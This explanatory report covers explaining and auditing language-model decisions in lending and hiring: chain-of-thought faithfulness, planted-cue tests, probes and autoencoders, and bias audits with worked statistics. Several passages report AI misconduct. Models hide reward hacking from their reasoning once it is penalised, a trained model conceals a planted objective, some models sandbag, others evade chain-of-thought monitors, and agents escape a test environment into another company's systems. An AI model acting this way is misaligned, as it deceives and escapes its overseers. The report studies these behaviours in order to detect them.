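Some lawyers think that this judgement sets the wrong standard. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by the law firm Debevoise, accepts that nobody can trace how a language model produces an answer, but argues that human decisions are not much better understood. For example, a loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy affected her decision to refuse a loan, or exactly why she doubted that the applicant's income from a second job would last.

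Debevoise distinguishes a model's inner workings from its rationale, the factors that mattered most. US credit law requires only the rationale. A company can also describe the steps it followed, the design of the model it chose and at least some of the data. Debevoise concludes that, for most decisions with generative AI, companies can already explain as much as people expect from a human.

The argument is convincing about inner workings, since the law has never required a loan officer to give a complete account of her thinking. It is much weaker about the rationale for a decision. Debevoise imagines a tool that scores job applications and can report the two factors that counted most, but those factors are difficult to report reliably. Debevoise says in the same post that a language model's explanation of its own output "almost certainly won't be accurate". The bank would then have to find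 the main factors with attribution methods, which work poorly when the input is a long file and the output is a written answer.

The bank can test a language model on hundreds of altered versions of a file, whereas a loan officer would soon recognise the applicant. How much explainability the bank loses also depends on what the language model replaces. Debevoise notes that a traditional algorithm probably scores a mortgage application today before an underwriter reviews it. If the language model takes over the scoring, the bank may lose a calculation that it could have checked line by line. That loss doesn't arise if the model only takes over reading the applicant's letter, because nobody could have checked a person's judgement that way either.

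## Do a generative model's stated reasons show why it answered as it did?

A bank that can't get reliable reasons from attribution methods could ask the language model why it recommended refusing the loan. The reply would be a self-explanation, meaning the reasons a model states for its own output. It would be clear and might be true, but in experiments, models have often left out something that demonstrably changed their answer and given other, acceptable-sounding reasons instead. A self-explanation is therefore useful for deciding what to check, but it doesn't establish why the model recommended refusal.

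### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A language model can state its reasons before or after it answers. In a chain of thought, it writes out its reasoning and then its answer. Developers train reasoning models, including the leading models of 2026, to do this at length. The bank can also ask the model to justify its recommendation after giving it.

A generative model generates each token based on the text before it, so its stated reasons can change its recommendation only if they come first.

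Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that asking a model to justify a recommendation runs it again on text that now includes the recommendation and the question. The justification is also generated text, with no special authority about the recommendation it explains. Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real. ChatGPT said they were, and the lawyers filed a brief citing cases that did not exist.

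Sarkar's conclusion that such a justification can't reflect how the model produced its answer seems slightly too strong. The same parameters produce both the answer and the justification, and the model reuses some of its earlier internal calculations when it continues a conversation. The justification could therefore be right, though nothing in the procedure ensures that it is.

### How a chain of thought can omit the cause

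Suppose a loan officer adds a note to the applicant's file: "I'd refuse this one, but what do you think?" The note can affect the model's recommendation directly, because it is still in the input when the model writes its answer. It can also have an indirect effect, by making the model's reasoning more likely to focus on the missed payments and leave out the letter about the faulty direct debit.

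In the second case, the written reasoning does lead to the refusal, and every sentence in it may be true, but the officer won't learn from it that the model would have recommended approval without the note. A fluent explanation can still omit the note's influence, because the model learned to write from human texts, and people who explain a refusal usually mention missed payments rather than a colleague's hunch.

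Sometimes the text itself shows that a model's stated reasoning is incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make an error in their written steps and then reach the right answer without correcting the mistake. For example, a model might subtract outgoings of £1,900 from an income of £2,400, write "£400", and then give the repayment limit that follows from £500. The written steps lead to a different limit, so the model must have done part of the calculation outside the text.

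### Testing with a planted cue

Researchers usually don't know the true reasons for a model's answer, so they create a situation in which they know one of them:

1. Run the model on a question and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different answer, such as the officer's note, and run the model again.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue pointed to.
4. Read the stated reasons in those cases and count how many mention the cue's influence.

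The result is a ratio:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasons mention the cue / all answers that changed to match the cue

Suppose the bank tries this on 600 files for which the model recommends approval when there is no note.

| Result after adding the note | Files |
|---|---|
| Still approve | 400 |
| Changed to refuse, and the reasoning mentions the note | 50 |
| Changed to refuse, and the reasoning doesn't mention the note | 150 |

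The acknowledgement rate is 50/200, or 25%. This excludes the 400 unchanged files because the note may have had no effect on them. Random sampling, rather than the note, may have changed some of the 200 answers. If 20 of them would have changed on a rerun anyway, the reasoning for those answers correctly omitted the note as a cause, and the rate is nearer 50/180, or 28%.

Deciding what counts as a mention is also hard. The sentence "The officer leans towards refusal, but I will assess the file independently" refers to the note but denies its influence. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For cues that suggested an answer the user favoured, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance.

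Even if a model's stated reasoning mentioned every cue that researchers planted, the test would cover only the cues they thought to plant. The reasoning might mention every planted officer's note, for example, but omit the effect of a postcode that nobody tested.

### What the tests have found since 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose the option in that position when answering new questions. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and when the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they still argued for that answer in detail.

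Those models came before reasoning models, whose training might have made a difference. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding six types of cue to multiple-choice exam questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. According to Young, the reasoning that left out the cue was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off.

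Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published parameters, most of them newer, using 498 questions and the same six types of cue. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How developers had trained a model mattered more to its rate than its size did. When the cue was a suggested answer, much like the loan officer's note, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time on average.

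These rates are mostly higher than Anthropic's, but differences in cue wording and scoring could explain part of that. The spread among the 12 models is more informative, because the same test was used for all of them. A bank can't assume that a result for one reasoning model applies to the one it uses.

Young also counted keywords that referred to the cue, which appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers that followed. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most things. Either way, a bank that saved only the final answer would lose most of the evidence that a cue was involved.

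Models can also acknowledge some kinds of hints far more often than others, which a single average would not show. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Newer models do not necessarily disclose more of their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. However, the evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

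### Google's accidental penalty

Developers could try to fix a model's reasoning by penalising what they don't want to see in it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how this went wrong in a Google training run. The run concerned reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the automatic grader through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google penalised shortcuts, but the penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

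According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

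A model can reduce a penalty on its reasoning by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and here it evidently taught the model to stop mentioning them. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and did not feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

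Suppose a lender trying to prevent discrimination fine-tunes a model with a penalty whenever its reasoning refers to an applicant's nationality. The references would disappear, but the model might still use nationality in its decisions. An auditor who read the reasoning would then find less evidence of discrimination than before.

A model's written reasoning can misrepresent what it is doing even when training doesn't penalise the reasoning directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment with a KL penalty, a common training term that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. Models trained with the penalty learned to take shortcuts while writing as if they were really solving the problem. A plausible reason is that the earlier model wrote honest-looking solutions.

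### An audit of language models in hiring

Most of these tests use exam questions or programming tasks. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) audited four language models that screened job applicants. The researchers generated a résumé that met every requirement for each of 14 jobs, then made variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Fifteen experts checked that the résumés suited the jobs. Because the researchers knew exactly what had changed, they could check whether the models' judgements changed with it.

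Scores out of 100 usually changed when the qualifications on a résumé changed, but decisions to shortlist or reject often didn't. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the full résumé an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three preferred ones. When the model had to choose between shortlisting and rejecting, it shortlisted every version every time.

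Roy and colleagues also had the models state, for each qualification, whether the résumé contained evidence of it. The models reliably detected added qualifications, but when the researchers removed three required ones, detection rates ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. A model's statement that a candidate has the necessary experience can therefore be wrong about the résumé, whether or not it explains the decision.

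The order of the résumés had a large effect on the models' choices. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time. With four résumés, the models picked the strongest most often when it came last.

A comparison of Indian surnames from officially disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames found no statistically significant overall effect on scores, but a few individual pairs differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B scored one résumé with two qualifications missing at 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, and the researchers picked out these examples afterwards, so the differences may be noise, though even a random difference could hurt an applicant.

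Roy and colleagues warn that reasons can be consistent with a résumé and a decision without showing how the model reached that decision. For example, a model influenced by the order of the résumés could pick the second candidate and cite three years of relevant experience, which could be true and a good reason to hire. If the recruiter swapped the résumés and the model picked the other candidate, it could cite something equally true about that one. The recruiter could check both explanations against the résumés and find nothing wrong.

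### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

The best defence of chains of thought is that models sometimes need them to reach an answer. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so when a problem takes more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do in long multiplication. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore treats the written reasoning as part of the model's computation and as an opportunity to catch misbehaviour.

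Researchers can test this by changing the model's written reasoning. They might cut the reasoning short, or insert an error and let the model continue, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does. In the loan example, the bank could change "missed several payments" to "missed no payments" in the reasoning without changing the file. If the recommendation stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that sentence.

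The evidence supports the view that a model's answers depend on its written reasoning when problems are hard. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which answers depended more on the written steps when the problem needed more computation and when developers had trained the model for reasoning. Larger models without that training tended to answer without relying on the steps they wrote. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings, but also work showing that a model can keep generating reasoning long after it has settled on its answer.

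Many high-stakes decisions may be easy enough for a model to make without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well Astra answers without any written reasoning. It succeeded half the time on tasks that probably take people 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite, but only months earlier the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. The suite contains puzzles rather than loan files, so the comparison is loose, but a loan officer or recruiter often spends less than 15 minutes on a file. If a model could decide such a case without writing anything down, the reasons it writes may play no part in its decision.

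A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still be incomplete. In the example of the officer's note, the recommendation depended on the written reasoning, which depended on a note it never mentioned. Altering the reasoning would show that it affected the recommendation, but would not reveal the note.

A model's stated reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read another model's chain of thought and found that GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking, because the other model often wrote out its plan. If a lending model writes that an applicant's surname suggests a high-risk group, the bank has an excellent reason to investigate. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the model ignored the surname, particularly if it was trained not to mention surnames.

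### Can training bring the reasons closer to the decision?

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained a small language model on mortgage applications to write its reasoning, then an explanation, then its decision. They rewarded the whole sequence when the decision matched the lender's recorded one. They intended this to favour explanations that pick out the facts good decisions depend on.

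The model's decisions improved. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrong approvals and missed ones and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.723 to 0.897. GPT-5 scored 0.730. Loan professionals also preferred the model's explanations to those of the untrained model. But the reward depended on the decision and, for letters to consumers, on tone, so a model could earn it with an explanation that left out the real cause. Professionals who rate explanations are judging how plausible they are. The method allows explanations to influence decisions without ensuring that they are complete.

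*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard, that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called two numbers "max" and "min", although "max" was not the highest value the code could return. When the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

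They collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. The models became substantially better at this, even on a planted-cue test they had not been trained on. This is some evidence against Sarkar's view that accurate self-explanation is impossible, though a model could learn to predict its own behaviour without observing its internal workings. Results were weaker and mixed when models were trained to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is what a refused applicant would want.

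Success with planted cues may also be weak evidence of success on ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts in which one training method produced a gain of 35 percentage points with planted cues but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

For a single disputed decision, the bank can test the stated reason by editing the file, instead of asking the model to predict its own behaviour. If the stated reason is missed payments, the bank can remove them from every document in the file and run the original and edited versions 30 times each. A rise from 3 approvals to 25 would confirm that the missed payments mattered. No change would mean either that the stated reason was false or that the debt alone was enough for a refusal, and removing the debt as well would help to show which. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations each made 5 to 15 edits and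 cost about $1 to $2. Long loan files would cost more, but probably still far less than an hour of a loan officer's time.

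## What can be learned by looking inside a generative model?

Editing a loan file can show that missed payments affected a language model's answer, but not how the model used them. Researchers who can record the model's internal activity can look for that directly. They sometimes find information that doesn't appear in the model's output, such as a guess about where a person comes from. But in the most relevant test so far, their tools didn't help predict which changes to the input would change the output, which is what a refused applicant most needs to know.

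As the model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. It is difficult to turn these lists into something a person can read.

### Probes: is a piece of information present?

A probe is a small classifier that detects one piece of information in the activations. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its language model works out from an applicant's letter that English is not their first language. It could train a probe in four steps:

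1. Collect several hundred letters by people whose first language is known.
2. Run the model on each letter and record the activations at one layer.
3. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted total is high for non-native writers and low for native ones.
4. Test the weights on letters that played no part in choosing them.

The blog post *The Story So Far* gives an example with an imaginary model of three neurons. Their average activity on texts about cats is 0.8, 0 and 0.35, and these numbers can serve as weights for scoring new texts. A text with activity of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.665. A text with activity of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.035, so it is probably about something else.

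An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To check, researchers change the activations while the model is running, which they call steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the pattern that the probe detects, and α sets the strength of the change. If adding the "non-native writer" pattern turns approvals into refusals, but adding a random pattern of the same size doesn't, the information probably affects the recommendation.

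*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used steering on Claude Opus 4.6. They found a pattern for "this is a test" by comparing the model's activations on a prompt that mentioned testing with those on a matched prompt that didn't. On three safety tests, subtracting the pattern made the model less likely to write that it suspected it was being tested.

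### Sparse autoencoders: splitting activity into readable parts

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, here called components, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Training looks for the dictionary d and amounts a that minimise

‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

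The first term penalises differences from the real activations, and the second penalises using many components at once. For example, the activations (2, 1, 3) could be twice the component (1, 0, 1) plus the component (0, 1, 1). Both components contribute to the third activation, so it would be hard to interpret alone.

People or another language model then read the texts in which each component is most active and label it, for example as "late payments". Researchers usually call the components "features", but they are not input variables like debt. To check whether a component matters, researchers set its amount to zero or raise it, then let the model continue. If the late-payments component contributed to the refusal, removing it should make approval more likely.

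The dictionary may lack a component for the idea that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that such gaps are unpredictable and that components can be hard to label.

### Attribution graphs: tracing one answer

An attribution graph shows which components led to a particular output. To build one, researchers split the model's activations into components, use gradients to estimate how much each component raised or lowered later ones, and drop the weak links. The remaining links connect the input words to the output.

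In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a component for "ends in 91" was already active while the model was reading the question, and it outweighed a component for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. The model had evidently worked out the answer before the tool returned its result, and then largely ignored that result. A lending agent could ignore a credit report in the same way and still produce a recommendation that looked ordinary.

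The links in a graph are estimates, so they also need checking. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and tested the steps by steering. If a model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, replacing the activity for Texas with that for California should change the answer to Sacramento.

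Each graph explains one token. A full account of a 500-token loan recommendation would need hundreds of graphs, though the bank might accept just the one for the token "refuse".

All these methods can find patterns that mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics detected responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A sensible check is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model. If the explanation looks just as good there, it isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

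### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide its reason for doing so.

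*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective. Those three could study the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

This is good evidence for giving auditors more than chat access. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so we can't conclude from the game that reading activations made the difference. Later experiments suggest that much of the teams' success came from the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents repeat the audit with different tools. Agents that could search only the early training documents often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. Agents in earlier work had succeeded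 with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but it may have mainly been a complicated way to search them.

A sparse autoencoder can still give an auditor a lead. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the same objective into an open model, which almost never revealed it when questioned. One component was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. A link between such different behaviours would make an auditor suspicious. But the component also responded to chemistry and other technical text in the original model, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led a team to the objective.

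The value of internal access also depends on the audit task. AuditBench's AI investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model. In a UK government game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably spot models that underperformed on purpose.

### Can people read single neurons after all?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron is one unit in a layer and has one activation per token. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

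In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

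The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number. It depends on how much weak activity the analyst counts and on what qualifies as one job. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether to count that as one job or three is partly a matter of taste.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy task. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with activity predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching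 the neuron off.

Anthropic published related results on 23 November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and adds the name "John" for both. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

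Both results suggest that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. But the 1% figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could do unrelated jobs on different occasions without ever doing two at once.

However, being able to interpret individual neurons is not enough to interpret a decision. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied needed 320 per layer. At that rate, a loan file of 2,000 tokens would leave an auditor with 640,000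 activations to read in each layer, even if every one had a clear label.

Most of this evidence comes from open models, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that using neurons to detect harmful text usually worked less well than using classifiers trained for the purpose, but using them to steer models worked about as well as trained methods did.

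### Descriptions in plain language

A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to recreate the activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which researchers score as

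1 − (error of the recreated activations / error of always guessing the average)

Perfect copies score 1, and the autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have helped researchers find the cause of at least one fault in a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, as if the user were a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

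Researchers can also test a description of a model's activations by editing it. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always chose an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. In a similar experiment on rhymes, the edit worked only about half the time.

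Nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true, and many contain false details. A description of a text about a Korean dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. In their tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful. Chen's alternative training method limited the increase.

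Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that penalising false claims directly for a short period at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training mostly made them vague.

Even a true description of an activation may have no bearing on the model's decision. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks each claim separately against the activations, but explicitly does not treat a correct claim as an account of what the model goes on to compute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a description can distinguish an activation from others without explaining it.

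### What this offers a refused applicant

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a description reveals that a hint caused a mistake, which is close to the applicant's question. In their version of the planted-cue test, Qwen3-8B received 30 questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, another model tried to work out from the description whether the mark was the cause. Scores improved early in training, but further training and several redesigns brought no clear gain. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

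Karvonen and colleagues found the same problem with more varied behaviour. They asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a tool that answers questions about activations than it did from the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them, which the descriptions stated for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The result applies only to reading activations, because the agent could not intervene on them.

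These tools seem more useful for finding what a model has inferred about a person. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about a writer's age group or native language, it usually answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. If a description of the loan model's activity repeatedly mentions a non-native speaker, the bank has a specific suspicion to test. It can rewrite the applicant's letter in fluent English without changing the facts and see whether approvals become more common. That result would be far stronger evidence than the description. The bank might also arrive at the suspicion more easily by having a stronger model read the letter, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen3-8B at identifying such traits from the text alone.

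A bank that rents its model through a vendor's interface usually can't record activations, so it would need the vendor to run these tools.

There is little evidence from real high-stakes decisions. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* mentions research that found a new class of biomarkers inside a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease. That is a lead for medical research, but it doesn't explain any one patient's diagnosis. US law requires lenders to give the specific reasons for refusing credit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the inability to see inside models is a legal barrier to using them for mortgage assessments, but a lender could read every neuron and still not know which facts in the file were decisive. The experiments on hints, rhymes and planted objectives don't establish that any of these techniques would satisfy a credit or employment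 law, a medical regulator or an auditor's criterion.

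## How does an external audit work, and what access does it need?

An auditor can often find out whether a model treats groups of people differently without looking inside it. For a hiring tool, it can be enough to know who applied, which group each person belongs to and whom the employer selected. An auditor needs deeper access to settle other questions, such as whether the answers a company provides really come from the model it uses. Audits can also fall short for reasons other than access. New York City requires audits of hiring tools, yet researchers have found few published ones, partly because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

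### The steps of an audit

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen résumés, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats men and women alike. The audit has seven steps:

1. Set the scope, such as the version of the tool that the employer used for sales jobs in 2026.
2. Choose a criterion, such as that women's selection rate must be at least 80% of men's.
3. Get access to what the test needs, here each applicant's sex and result.
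4. Choose a sample, such as everyone who applied that year.
5. Run the test by comparing the two selection rates.
6. State the finding and how uncertain it is.
7. Agree on a remedy if the tool fails, and test again afterwards.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) recommends that evaluators decide before running a test what result would be a concern. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a ratio of 0.78 might be tempted to choose 0.75 as the threshold.

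A narrow scope makes it easier to reach a clear finding. Bogen says testing against a defined standard can be very effective in getting companies to act, while a broad exploration can turn up harms nobody expected. An audit of selection rates by sex, for example, would not reveal that the tool rejects people who took a year off for cancer treatment.

Timing also affects what an auditor can learn. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, distinguishes audits before deployment, which test the uses developers expect, from audits after deployment, which examine how the system has behaved. An early audit can prevent harm, but the employer doesn't yet have results for real applicants. Diakopoulos points out that either kind of audit only produces information, which a regulator, a court or the public still has to act on.

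### Who pays and who sets the questions

Bogen judges an audit's independence by how much the company controls which systems the auditor examines and what the auditor may ask and publish. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the usual level of access for each type of auditor, and more independent auditors tend to have less access.

| | Internal audit | Commissioned audit | Fully independent audit |
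|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The company's own staff | An outside firm that the company hires | A regulator, researchers or journalists |
| Who pays | The company | Usually the company | A public budget, a grant or a news organisation |
| Who sets the questions | The company | The company and the auditor, unless a law sets them | The auditor, or the law for a regulator |
| Usual access | White-box | Partial, under agreed conditions | Black-box for researchers and journalists, often more for regulators |

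An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) cites research on air pollution that found false data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors.

A company can keep control of an outside investigation even when the investigators have no financial conflict of interest. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe an example. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

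### A bias audit worked through

Suppose the auditor of a hiring tool gets these results for two groups of applicants.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Group B | 250 | 45 | 18% |

The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, which here is 18%/30% = 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate further. Wright and colleagues stress that this threshold is a convention, and that a ratio above or below it doesn't establish whether an employer has discriminated.

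The gap of 12 percentage points could partly be due to chance, since a different set of applicants would have produced slightly different rates. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/250) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the gap, about two standard errors in each direction, runs from roughly 4 to 20 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The evidence that the ratio is below 0.80 is a little weaker, because the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.43 to 0.84.

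Sample size makes a large difference. If the groups had 20 and 50 applicants, with the same selection rates, the interval for the gap would run from about −11 to 35 points, and the auditor could conclude very little. To measure the gap to within two points, the auditor would need about 3,400 applicants in each group.

The auditor can establish that the gap exists without an explanation of the model, but this doesn't reveal the cause. For example, the 450 people might have applied for two different jobs.

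| | Group A: selected/applied | Group B: selected/applied | Selection rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 48/120 | 12/30 | 40% |
| Job 2 | 12/80 | 33/220 | 15% |

Within each job, the two groups have the same chance of selection, but the overall ratio is still 0.60 because most of group B applied for the job that is harder to get. Pooling jobs can also hide a real bias if a gap in one job offsets the opposite gap in another. An auditor should therefore compare people who applied for the same job, though this makes the samples smaller.

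An auditor also can't tell from the selection rates whether the tool or a recruiter's later choices produced the gap, or whether the groups were equally qualified. A rejected applicant in group B learns something important about the system from these rates, but not whether the employer should have interviewed them.

### New York's Local Law 144

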